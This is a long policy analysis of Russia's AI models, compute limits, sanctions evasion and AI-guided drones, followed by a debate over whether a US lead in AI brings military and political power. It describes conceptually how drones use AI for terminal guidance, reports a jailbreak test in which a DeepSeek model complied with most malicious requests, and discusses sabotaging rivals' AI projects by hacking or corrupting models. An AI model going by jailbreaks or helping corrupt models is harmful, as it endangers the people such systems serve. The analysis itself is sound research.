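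GigaChat 4's scores are hard to reconcile. Sber reports 81% on SWE-Bench Verified, the same as CAISI measured for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April. But on DeepSWE, which tests models on longer programming tasks, GigaChat 4 scored 35% and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 74%. Developers have had years to optimise their models for SWE-Bench Verified, so DeepSWE is probably the better guide to real work. Sber compared its model with several foreign ones but left out Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8, which are among the strongest open-weight models. Faisal notes that no independent evaluator had tested GigaChat 4 by 28 November.

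Sber published a detailed comparison for its previous model in July 2026. The table gives some results from its model card, *GigaChat 3.5 Ultra*.

| Test | Type of task | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubQ | Factual questions in Russian | 81 | 78 |
| TAU2-bench | Helping customers by using tools | 69 | 66 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 43 | 45 |
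| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions | 76 | 81 |
| MATH 500 | Competition mathematics | 86 | 91 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | Long tasks on a command line | 13 | 29 |
| Average of Sber's 15 tests | | 60.1 | 61.0 |

DeepSeek had released V3.2 on 1 December 2025, so Sber took about seven months to match it on these tests. V3.2 had only matched a Google model from March 2025 on Epoch's index. Together, these lags put GigaChat 3.5 at least 15 months behind the best American models. The real gap was probably larger, because Sber chose the tests, included several in Russian, and used a version of V3.2 that answers without first reasoning at length.

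Sber's chief executive, German Gref, gives similar figures for the lag behind China. In June 2026 he put it at six to eight months and called it "not critical" (RIA Novosti, *Греф рассказал о темпах развития ИИ в России*, 2026). In September he put it at about six months and feared that it would last (Govorit Moskva, *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ*). Yandex's head of AI development, Alexander Krainov, agreed with him about how hard the work had become (BFM.ru, *«Сбер» и «Яндекс» признали отставание российской ИИ-отрасли от Китая и США*, 2026). Gref has an interest in asking for more computing power but little reason to exaggerate his own bank's weakness, so six months is more likely to be too low than too high.

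Yandex's newest open model, Alice AI Foundation LLM, is much smaller. Released in September, it has 80 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and Yandex trained it on 18 trillion tokens, according to Sputnik's *俄Yandex互联网公司开发出大语言模型Alice AI Foundation LLM* (2026). It is an experimental base model, meaning Yandex has not yet trained it to follow instructions. Yandex claims it beats some larger open models and does especially well on facts that interest Russian speakers (Open Systems' *Яндекс разместил в открытом доступе свою новую ИИ-модель* (2026)).

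Both companies have a large home market with few Western rivals left. Yandex's browser, which includes its Alice assistant, has 71 million monthly users, according to iFeng's *消失的大国* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Russian AI. Many of them may use it only as a browser. A Russian company does not need a frontier model to keep customers who cannot easily pay for Claude or ChatGPT.

### Compute, chipmaking and people

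Gref blames the lag on computing power. He says the winners are now the companies that can run many experiments in parallel. He also thinks Chinese companies face no such limit, according to Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026). But DeepSeek's founder told investors that China's own gap lay mainly in compute.

Yandex and Sber launched their best-known supercomputers before the West tightened its sanctions in 2022. These machines run mainly on Nvidia's V100 and A100 chips, both older than the H100. The most powerful, Yandex's Chervonenkis, has fallen out of the top hundred in the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. That ranking is a poor guide to AI capacity because many AI companies never submit their clusters to it.

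Sber probably also has access to newer chips. It trained GigaChat 3.5 natively in an 8-bit format that Nvidia's data centre chips have supported in hardware only since the H100. Sber may have bought such chips through intermediaries or rented them abroad. Russian companies keep details of their data centres confidential, so Russia's share of the world's AI compute is hard to estimate.

In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex facilities that hold about 11% of Russia's data centre capacity, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). Most services soon returned, but full repairs could take up to six months, and Yandex permanently lost 3% of the affected customers' cloud data. The 11% figure covers data centres of all kinds, so the loss of AI capacity could be larger or smaller.

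AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026) reports that after the attacks President Putin signed a decree letting Russian companies use data centres abroad with the security services' permission. Kazakhstan is an obvious option. The Kazakh president says Yandex is the biggest employer there, and the Kazakh bank Freedom Holding is ordering up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips. At the usual eight chips per server, that is up to 2,400 chips, or roughly 6,000 H100-equivalents. Even if Russian companies could rent all of them, they would have less than a tenth of the capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger. Freedom's founder gave up his Russian citizenship and cut business ties with Russia in 2022, so he may not want Russian companies as customers.

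Russia cannot make up the shortage at home. Its factories mass-produce chips only at 90 to 180 nm, according to Huxiu's *消失的大国* (2026), a summary of the commentary that iFeng also published. The leading foundries used those processes around 2000. China's SMIC is at 7 nm and TSMC is moving to 2 nm, so Russia is much further behind China in chipmaking than in models. Russian factories can still make sensors, infrared cameras and simple chips for weapons.

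Electricity is another constraint. Putin told Sber's conference in November that shortages of power, grid capacity and complex components were becoming bottlenecks, and that overcoming them would take "new, massive investments". State spending on AI is hard to add up because much of it passes through state-controlled companies such as Sber and through funds and start-up programmes such as Skolkovo.

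Russia has long trained excellent mathematicians and programmers, but many of them work abroad, and iFeng says the best spend their peak years there. A leading specialist in Moscow may earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year, while one in Silicon Valley earns several times that in cash, plus shares. The war made the losses worse. The Moscow Times lists the exodus of skilled workers among the causes of a labour shortage that the Kremlin hopes AI will relieve. The number of AI specialists who have left since 2022 is uncertain.

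### How sanctions bind and how parts get through

Export controls forbid companies to sell advanced chips to any buyer in Russia, while blocking sanctions forbid Americans to do business with particular organisations, such as Sber. The blocking sanctions also limit the audience for Sber's GigaChat 4, since an American company could break the law by using it. Running the full model takes at least 16 H100s, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Russian customers.

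Russian buyers get around the controls through front companies, trading firms in third countries that order the parts as if for themselves and send them on to Russia. About 90% of Russia's microelectronics imports passed through China in 2023, according to *Russia’s AI industry fuels the war*, an October 2026 study by the Ukrainian think tank Kontur. India shipped more than $416 million of computer equipment and servers to Russia in 2024. These routes are slow, and sanctioned microelectronics cost Russian buyers twice what they did before the war.

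Since 2022 Russia has obtained about $4 billion of restricted chips from over 6,000 suppliers, according to Kontur. If Russia had spent all of that on AI servers at the prices in the Supermicro case, it would have bought about 225,000 H100-equivalents, or 1% of the world total at the end of 2025. The true figure must be far lower, because much of the money went on ordinary parts for weapons and machinery.

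Sanctions hurt Russian model developers more than Russian drone makers because a training cluster needs thousands of matching chips, fast links between them, and engineers who can get spare parts. A drone needs only one small computer, and a dealer can hide hundreds of those in a shipment of ordinary electronics.

Western governments have also left many of the companies involved unsanctioned. Kontur identified 106 companies and institutions in Russian AI, and 38 of them were under no sanctions anywhere. Only nine were under sanctions from all four of Ukraine, the United States, the EU and Britain. Of the 34 that develop AI for drones, ground robots and weapon systems, 15 were under no sanctions, most of them private firms that entered the business during the war. The study's totals for each government are less reliable, since its chart shows 50 companies under Ukrainian sanctions and the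 figure in its text is 58. More sanctions would raise costs for Russian firms, but a company that already buys through intermediaries can continue to do so.

### What AI does in a drone

In an ordinary attack drone, a camera sends video to a pilot by radio, and the pilot sends steering commands back. Jammers drown out that link with noise. The drone is most exposed in the last few hundred metres, where it flies low near the enemy's jammers and hills or buildings can block the signal. AI replaces the link in several steps:

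1. **Navigation.** The drone compares the ground below it with stored images of the area and works out where it is, so it can reach the area without satellite positioning.
2. **Recognition.** A small neural network, which engineers have trained on labelled pictures of vehicles and people, marks likely targets in the video.
3. **Selection.** A pilot chooses one of them, or the software does.
4. **Terminal guidance.** The computer finds the chosen object again in every new frame, measures how far it is from the centre of the picture, and steers to reduce that distance. It can go on doing this after the radio link has gone.

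A drone flying at 20 metres a second that loses its link 300 metres from a truck has 15 seconds left to fly. At 30 frames a second, its computer can correct its course up to 450 times in that time without help from the pilot. It can still fail if the truck drives under trees or the software has locked on to a decoy.

A drone doesn't need a language model to recognise tanks. A network that does this can run on a board about the size of a credit card, so Russia's place in the model rankings is a poor guide to the quality of its drones. A weak AI industry would matter more for tasks such as planning operations or finding flaws in enemy software, where stronger general models help.

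### What the war has shown so far

The V2U, a Russian attack drone, is one of the best-documented cases. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence service reported finding a Chinese minicomputer with an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor in a V2U it had examined. That physical evidence is solid, but the service's statement that the drone could search for and choose targets by itself is harder to check. Kontur, writing 16 months later, lists the V2U among drones with some autonomous functions, usually target recognition and terminal guidance, and knows of no fully autonomous Russian drone.

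The same list includes the Lancet, a widely used attack drone, and the Geran-4 and Geran-5, long-range drones from the family that began as copies of the Iranian Shahed. AI has spread from a few experimental models to several drone types. It is uncertain how many of the drones Russia launches have these functions. Units of the state arms group Rostec are also working on swarms, in which drones coordinate, but Kontur found no record of their use.

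Software developers are also working on AI to help Russia's military with battlefield command and with detecting enemy drones. At home, the security services use facial recognition in city cameras to track men of conscription age, which helps supply the army with soldiers.

Ukraine uses the same methods. On 1 June 2025 its security service attacked Russian bombers with 117 drones that it had smuggled into Russia in trucks, and said that AI could take over any drone that lost its signal. The following month the company Auterion announced that it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 AI guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. No comparable public figure exists for a Russian system.

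CSIS estimated in 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, hitting ten vehicles takes 50 to 100 ordinary drones but only 13 or 14 with the software. The estimate describes Ukrainian systems and relies partly on people who build or use them. Results probably vary a lot with weather, jamming and the type of target. Even half that improvement, though, would be worth far more than the price of a small computer.

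Western support gives Ukraine an advantage mainly in cost and supply. Ukrainian companies can buy American chips legally, while Russian ones pay double and wait because of sanctions. The parts themselves are often similar, and sanctions have so far not taken American technology out of Russian drones. According to Kontur, 69% of the 174 components that investigators traced in the Shahed, Lancet and Orlan-10 drones were of American origin.

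Each side also adapts to the other. In late November 2026 Charter 97, a Belarusian opposition site, reported that one type of Ukrainian interceptor drone had destroyed 1,200 Shaheds in a month. That is a wartime claim, but it suggests an advantage in guidance can fade quickly once the enemy finds a cheap defence. Such experience may be Russia's main asset in AI. Its engineers can see within weeks how their software performs against a capable opponent, which no American or Chinese laboratory can test at home.

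### A third power or China's customer

The case for Russia as a third competitor starts with the models that Sber and Yandex trained themselves instead of adapting someone else's. Russia's digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, expects the government to register at least two "sovereign" models by spring 2027 (Церковный, *Шадаев*, 2026). Schools, hospitals and government offices would be expected to give such models priority. Moscow also hopes to export this approach, which puts domestic models under state control (Atlantic Council, *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling*, 2026).

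AI sovereignty has limits even inside Russia. Charter 97's *Санкции оставили Россию без передовых чипов для развития ИИ* (2026) reports that the oil company Rosneft objected to a requirement that models be developed only by Russian companies on Russian data, calling it technically unworkable. Sber's models also borrow heavily from Chinese research. Sber describes GigaChat 3 as "inspired by DeepSeek V3" but trained from scratch on its own data (*GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview*). The instructions for the next version, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, refer users to DeepSeek's guide for running a model of that size. In a quarter of its layers, GigaChat 4 uses DeepSeek's method for reading long texts.

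This borrowing gives China little power over Sber, because DeepSeek cannot take back designs it has published. But it means Sber tends to adopt ideas some months after a Chinese company has proved them, which fits the lag Gref describes.

Russia depends on China much more for hardware. China is the main route for Russia's imported microelectronics, and 67% of supplies of the drone components Kontur describes came through it. Beijing could reduce Russian drone production by policing Chinese traders, at least until Russian buyers found other routes. But many of the parts are American, so China is often a middleman for products that it does not make and that Washington is also trying to keep from reaching Russia.

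China has been less helpful with its own advanced chips. Gref went to China in May 2026 to discuss access to its best chips, but the talks were inconclusive, a person with knowledge of them told Reuters (AsiaOne). China has few to spare because Huawei cannot make enough even for Chinese developers. Chinese sellers might also worry about American sanctions.

Joining the World AI Cooperation Organization as a founding member has not changed this, though Chan and Tang describe membership as a way for Russia to gain a voice in setting standards. The founders signed in July, and in late November Russia was still struggling to replace the Nvidia chips it could no longer import. If Beijing regarded Russia as an equal partner in AI, Russia would probably have received at least a small supply of Huawei's best chips by then.

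Russia is therefore closer to a customer dependent on China, mostly for hardware, than to a third competitor. If Beijing cut off components, Sber could keep running GigaChat on the chips it has, but drone factories would run short of parts as their stocks ran down.

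## Whether a technological lead becomes military and political power

Russia uses AI in combat although its models are more than a year behind the best American ones. A country can evidently gain military strength from AI without being near the frontier, so being ahead may bring a country little extra strength. People who want the United States to seek dominance think a lead will matter more within a few years, once models can do the work of scientists, engineers and military planners.

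Those who argue for seeking dominance in AI assume that frontier AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power, and that the leader can stay ahead long enough to use its advantage. They also assume that democracies will use that power better than the Chinese government would, and that seeking dominance will not create worse dangers than it prevents.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

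The fullest recent version of the argument is Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026. The company expects AI to amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center" by 2028. In the paper's first scenario, Washington has tightened chip controls, made distillation harder and promoted American AI abroad, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead growing. When an American company in this scenario makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview in April 2026, China cannot match it until 2029 or 2030.

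In the second scenario Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones, and Chinese companies and the Chinese army adopt them faster than the Americans adopt theirs. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries on older Chinese chips, which China can spare because it uses American ones at home. The gap between the models in this scenario is roughly the same as today's, so Anthropic is claiming that a lead of a few months, which looks comfortable now, would be too small in 2028.

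Anthropic would gain from the policies it recommends, since they would weaken Chinese competitors that often undercut its prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that the paper came out during President Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating chip controls. It also reports that Anthropic has had a $200 million Pentagon contract and that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition. But Anthropic has also given up some business for its position. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company, told a Senate committee that since September 2025 it has refused to sell to companies with majority Chinese owners anywhere in the world. Anthropic's financial interest is a reason to look for support outside the company, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

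In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coalition of democracies, or "entente", that would secure its own supply of chips, block its adversaries' supply and use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". It would then offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it, until even its rivals found it better to stop competing. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) added that members would share chips and chipmaking machines freely, defend one another with AI and reject its use for repression. Pax Silica differs from this coalition because several of its members are not democracies.

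### How a model becomes a military capability

An army has much to do before it can rely on a new AI model. Testers check it on military tasks, such as finding missile launchers in satellite images, and see whether decoys fool it. Engineers install it on computers cut off from the internet, because secret data cannot go to a public data centre. Those computers need advanced chips, and the people who maintain them need security clearance. Officials negotiate a contract that covers the price, the updates and what the army may use the model for. Staff learn what kinds of mistakes it makes. Commanders revise their doctrine, the rules for how units fight and who makes which decisions.

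The last step often determines how useful the earlier ones are. Suppose an air strike takes 24 hours to prepare: six to analyse images, six to get approval and 12 to move aircraft and weapons. A model that analyses the images instantly cuts the total to 18 hours. A better model won't reduce it further; for that, the army has to change who approves strikes or where it keeps its aircraft.

Anthropic says that a government can deploy a new capability "in weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes this in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his newsletter ChinAI. He notes that the company's evidence comes from Ukraine, where the cycle of developing and testing weapons has shrunk to weeks. He studied more than ten earlier general-purpose technologies and found that they took decades to spread. Electricity changed armies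 mainly through communications, transport and logistics, and less through weapons.

An army that already has drones at the front can load better software onto them within weeks. Reorganising its supply system around AI will take years, and developing large weapons takes even longer. A lead of a few months could therefore matter for drone guidance or hacking in a war already under way, but hardly at all for the design of a navy.

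### What armed forces have adopted

The United States is trying to shorten these steps. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened an internal website, GenAI.mil, that offers commercial models to about three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors. Its AI strategy of January 2026 calls for deploying the newest models within 30 days of their public release.

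The Pentagon has used AI for more than office work. Segal writes that Claude supported American military operations in Iran while the Pentagon was declaring Claude's developer, Anthropic, a supply-chain risk. The two had disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Their dispute shows that contract terms can delay military use of a model even when the model works and the military wants it. China's government would probably have less trouble with a reluctant supplier.

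In March 2025, NATO bought Maven Smart System, which combines battlefield data and uses AI to analyse them, from the American company Palantir. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements. That was one of the fastest in the alliance's history, but the American lead in some fields is only about six months. The purchase also gave the European members another American system to depend on.

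China's army is buying commercial AI too. Anthropic says the army's purchases include DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles and for hacking. Reuters reported that in February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco showed a vehicle that uses DeepSeek's AI for battlefield support tasks at up to 50 kilometres an hour. Such purchases and exhibits show which capabilities the army wants, but they are weak evidence that its soldiers have them.

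China's long-standing military-civil fusion plan aims to speed the flow of commercial technology to the army. Amodei has argued that China could direct more talent and money to military AI than the United States even if the two countries' models were equal. But Ding concludes in a forthcoming study that China shares technology, facilities and staff between civilian and military work much less efficiently than the United States does. American forces also seem to be ahead in using general-purpose AI models daily. However, China makes nearly all the world's civilian drones, which could matter more than a better model in a war fought with cheap drones.

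Nuclear weapons limit what any lead in AI can achieve, because a government that can destroy American cities need not give in to a United States with better AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei worries that powerful AI could undermine this deterrent by finding submarines, manipulating the people who operate the weapons or attacking the satellites that detect launches. The United States would be vulnerable to these methods too. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that work on the first of its new missile submarines began in 2020 and should end in 2031, which is far too slow to respond to a sudden advance in detection. Amodei concedes that such attacks may not be feasible. As long as they are not, China and Russia can deter an American attack regardless of how good their AI is.

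### Adoption in the two economies

Anthropic and Ding agree that economic power depends on how widely a country uses AI, but they disagree about which country is better at spreading its use. Anthropic fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster. Ding thinks China has a "diffusion deficit". His example is cloud computing, which companies generally need before they can use much AI. China has strong providers such as Alibaba, but its businesses adopt cloud services at half the American rate.

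In August 2025, China's State Council set targets under its "AI+" initiative for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to exceed 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By June 2025, 515 million people in China, or 36.5% of the population, were using generative AI, according to the China Internet Network Information Center. But someone who asks a phone to plan a holiday counts as a user, so China could come close to its targets without much change in how its companies work.

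About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The benefits are arriving slowly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, an August survey, found that 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share no higher than before. The best models improved a great deal over the same period, so better models alone are evidently not enough to raise that share.

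Ding draws a reason for the delay from OpenAI's account of building a software product without handwritten code. The product's three engineers had to redesign their jobs around instructing and monitoring AI agents, and for a time they spent every Friday cleaning up the agents' poor work. A bank or a ministry with thousands of staff would find such changes much harder.

These figures measure different things in the two countries, so they don't show which is ahead. The United States probably leads in offices, where cloud computing and software matter most. China is better placed in factories, since it installs more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Its planners also emphasize "embodied intelligence", meaning AI in robots and other machines. If most of the economic gain from AI comes from manufacturing, China could get more economic output from AI even if the United States leads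 in models.

### How long a lead has to last

How long a lead in AI gives a military advantage depends on how quickly each side fields new models. The leader's military head start equals its lead in models, plus the time its rival needs to field a model, minus the time it needs itself. Suppose the United States is six months ahead but takes 18 months to field a new model, while China takes 12. Both would finish in month 18, so the United States would have no military head start. It would have a one-year head start if its lead in models were 18 months, or if it kept the six-month lead and cut its fielding time to six months.

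Adopting AI a month sooner is therefore worth as much to the United States as extending its lead by a month. Faster adoption also doesn't require help from allies or provoke Chinese countermeasures on minerals. Anthropic also recommends adoption, but most of its proposals are about holding China back.

A short lead could still be decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research. The AI Futures Project has modelled a company whose AI systems do the work of a thousand times as many researchers as it had before, each as good as the best humans. In this model, progress becomes only 25 times faster because experiments still need chips. At that speed, the leader would make 12.5 years of ordinary progress in six months. Amodei compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines, and a rival that was six months behind when the acceleration began would face something like that gap.

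Ding doubts that transformative AI is so close. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and Anthropic gave 2028 in its paper of May 2026. A reader of Ding's newsletter replied that Ding barely considers what happens if AI does start to improve itself. The complaint is fair, since models improved faster in 2026 than in the year before. But Ding's point about slow adoption does not depend on slow research, because companies and armies would still need time to absorb whatever the laboratories produced.

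The case for chip controls also depends on the timing. Ding argues that if AI takes a decade or more to affect national power, the controls have smaller benefits and greater drawbacks, because China has time to build its own chip industry. The AI Futures Project, which strongly favours the controls, agrees that China will be in a strong position if the decisive advances come only in the 2030s.

The United States is unlikely to achieve a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic cites a study that puts the American advantage in compute at about 11 to one if Washington tightens the rules, up from roughly seven to one now. It also argues that the lead would be larger without smuggling, rented chips and distillation. But the AI Futures Project expected China to stay only three to six months behind through 2028, even with a fifth of America's compute, because China could pool most of its chips. In its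 scenario, a single Chinese national project gets 10% of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20%. The American advantage is therefore five to one between the countries but at most two to one between these two projects.

That forecast assumes enforcement stays weak, so it doesn't contradict Anthropic's first scenario. But it does show that the scenario depends on Washington enforcing its controls far better than it has so far and on China keeping its chips scattered. Two events in 2026 better illustrate what a lead of only a few months can do.

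### Mythos Preview and the repair of software

The first is the release of Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026. According to Anthropic, the model helped the developers of the web browser Firefox fix almost 20 times as many security flaws that month as their monthly average for 2025.

A short lead is unusually valuable in cyber defense because once users have installed a patch, an attacker who gets an equally good model a year later cannot exploit the flaw it fixes. Defenders need the lead only long enough to find the flaws and distribute the patches. One forecast had Chinese models matching Mythos Preview in March 2027, which would give its first users about 11 months.

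Much of that time is spent installing repairs, and rushing them is risky. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* that the US director of national intelligence blamed a November outage at the National Security Agency on the rush to patch flaws found with AI. Small organisations with old software may never install the repairs.

Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party could have used it to break into critical American systems. Ding grants that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require a laboratory to share its findings with the state, although the rules are vague about whom they cover. He doubts that AI helps attackers more than defenders, and reads the Firefox results as a sign that much of its software was already well protected. That last inference seems too optimistic,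 because suddenly finding 20 times as many flaws as usual means that many had gone undetected.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately and told the US government first. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not disclose the methods or name the algorithms, and says the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. The newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. The findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard common in online finance, according to a Financial Times report that Bloomingbit relayed.

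Encryption depends on a calculation that is easy with the right key and impractically slow without it. A mathematical weakness is a shortcut through that calculation. Replacing a weak method is much harder than repairing a browser, because both ends of every connection have to change and the method may be built into bank cards or satellites. Replacing it also doesn't protect old messages, because anyone who recorded them can decrypt them after learning the shortcut.

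A lead of a few months is therefore less useful in this case. Both companies moved their own switch to the newer standards forward to the first half of 2027, up to seven months after the announcement. The best Chinese models are probably at least six months behind in advanced mathematics, so a Chinese laboratory might find the same weaknesses at about the time the two companies finish switching. It could take longer, since the American laboratories used unreleased models. But two companies found such weaknesses independently, which suggests that others can, and rivals now know that the weaknesses exist. Most governments and banks will need more than seven months to switch.

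The US government could choose whom to tell about the discovery. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that it was new and valid after the Americans briefed the agency, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). On 2 December, before the companies made their announcement, the National Security Agency urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their switch. An ally that learns of a weakness later starts its repairs later and has no say in the timing.

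The head start could also help with spying, which gives a government a reason for secrecy unrelated to defence. According to a New York Times report relayed by Digg, the agency asked both companies to pause their cryptographic research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, the safest use of a lead is to replace weak cryptographic methods as fast as possible, at home and abroad, even though this destroys any value the secret has for spies.

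### Whether democracies would use the power better

The case for trusting democracies rests mainly on the Chinese government's current use of facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities in Xinjiang. Amodei argues that autocrats have always needed people to carry out their orders and that those people sometimes refuse, a limit that AI could remove.

However, a large American lead would do little for people inside China, because Chinese models are probably already good enough for the government to watch its own citizens. Amodei himself writes that AI-enabled repression may be the default outcome there. The lead might still prevent China from using AI to dominate other countries.

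Amodei also ranks democracies second, after the Chinese Communist Party, among the actors he worries about, because AI could let a few officials do what once required the cooperation of thousands. He would ban domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and wants courts or other bodies to be able to stop autonomous weapons. The magazine Current Affairs finds his division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies simplistic, and objects to giving such power to an American military that has recently attacked other countries. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic supports some of this criticism, since the government punished the company for trying to use its contract to limit surveillance and autonomous weapons.

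Courts, elections and a free press still make abuses easier to expose and reverse in the United States than in China. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want an overwhelming American lead, because the stronger a government becomes, the more protection against abuse depends on limits that Congress has not yet written.

Beijing says the United States wants a monopoly. Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by any single country" (Ng and Chan, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, 2026). In September China's commerce ministry accused Washington of seeking a "computing power monopoly" (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The charge is self-serving, given China's own hold on rare earths, and it is much more accurate for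 compute than for AI models.

China's offer to other countries is modest so far. Xi promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI tool for weather warnings, and he promised developing countries 5,000 AI training opportunities over five years. But his complaint appeals to other countries because even friends of the United States dislike depending on it. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, 2026) that his country wants "strategic autonomy". He added that the United States needs its technology deployed around the world to keep its position.

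Anthropic expects a commanding US lead in AI to give Washington leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. So far, the smaller lead it has now has given Washington more power over buyers of American technology than over Beijing.

### Racing and sabotage

Anthropic argues that a large lead makes AI safer because in a close race, companies would release models with less testing and governments would hesitate to regulate. It adds that Chinese laboratories take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading ones published any safety test results in 2025. A DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when CAISI used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

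Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wrote *The Hopium Wars* in reply to Amodei's original proposal. He argues that if the United States tries to win the AI race, China will almost certainly try too, and both will cut corners. He calls this a suicide race because he expects developers to build AI smarter than people before anyone knows how to control it, and both countries would then lose, whoever built it first. He proposes that each country set binding safety standards in its own interest, allow every AI tool that meets them, and hold back more general systems until their developers can show that they are controllable.

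The argument depends on how hard such systems are to control, which researchers dispute. If Tegmark is right about that, a lead is useful only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Anthropic says a lead would give democracies "critical breathing room", but in its favourable scenario American companies keep pulling further ahead. These companies also race one another. Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models were roughly tied in November 2026, so even if China were two years behind, each company would have a rival within weeks of it. Slowing them all down would require common rules. Amodei now proposes compulsory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous releases.

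Ding cites a theoretical study in which adding competitors sometimes makes the outcome safer, depending on how capable they are and what they know about one another. He also points out that tighter chip controls hinder the cooperation with China on safety that Anthropic says it wants.

A state that expects to lose the AI race might try to stop the leader instead of competing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect this to produce "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a form of deterrence modelled on nuclear deterrence. They argue that a state has good reason to sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, and that such projects are easy to damage. They expect each side to know this and therefore hold back from a bid for dominance. They say they are describing existing incentives, not recommending attacks.

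According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), sabotage could range from hacking or corrupting a model to destroying data centres or chip factories, but it is uncertain how likely or stable a standoff based on threats of sabotage would be. Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centres in October 2026 show that cheap weapons can reach such sites. But Ukraine and Russia were already at war, whereas a Chinese attack on a data centre in Tennessee could start a war between nuclear powers, so hacking is much more likely.

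Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can recognise a launch. A rival would find it much harder to tell from outside when an AI project is about to become decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the threat of sabotage works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it, and that better hardware and software would make any such arrangement temporary. It also notes that an unrestrained race raises the risk of escalation. The danger of sabotage is therefore a stronger argument against an open bid for dominance than against a modest lead, which gives a rival much less reason to risk sabotage.

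The United States could lower that danger by convincing China that it would not use a lead to attack. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes some drastic ways to do so. Washington could place valuable assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its word, or build weapons that physically cannot strike first. It could also arrange for some of its own key assets to be destroyed or locked automatically if it struck first. The paper considers it very unlikely that any American government would accept such measures today. The talks on AI that Trump and Xi agreed to in May require far less of either side, and in September China's commerce ministry said it was still willing to hold them.
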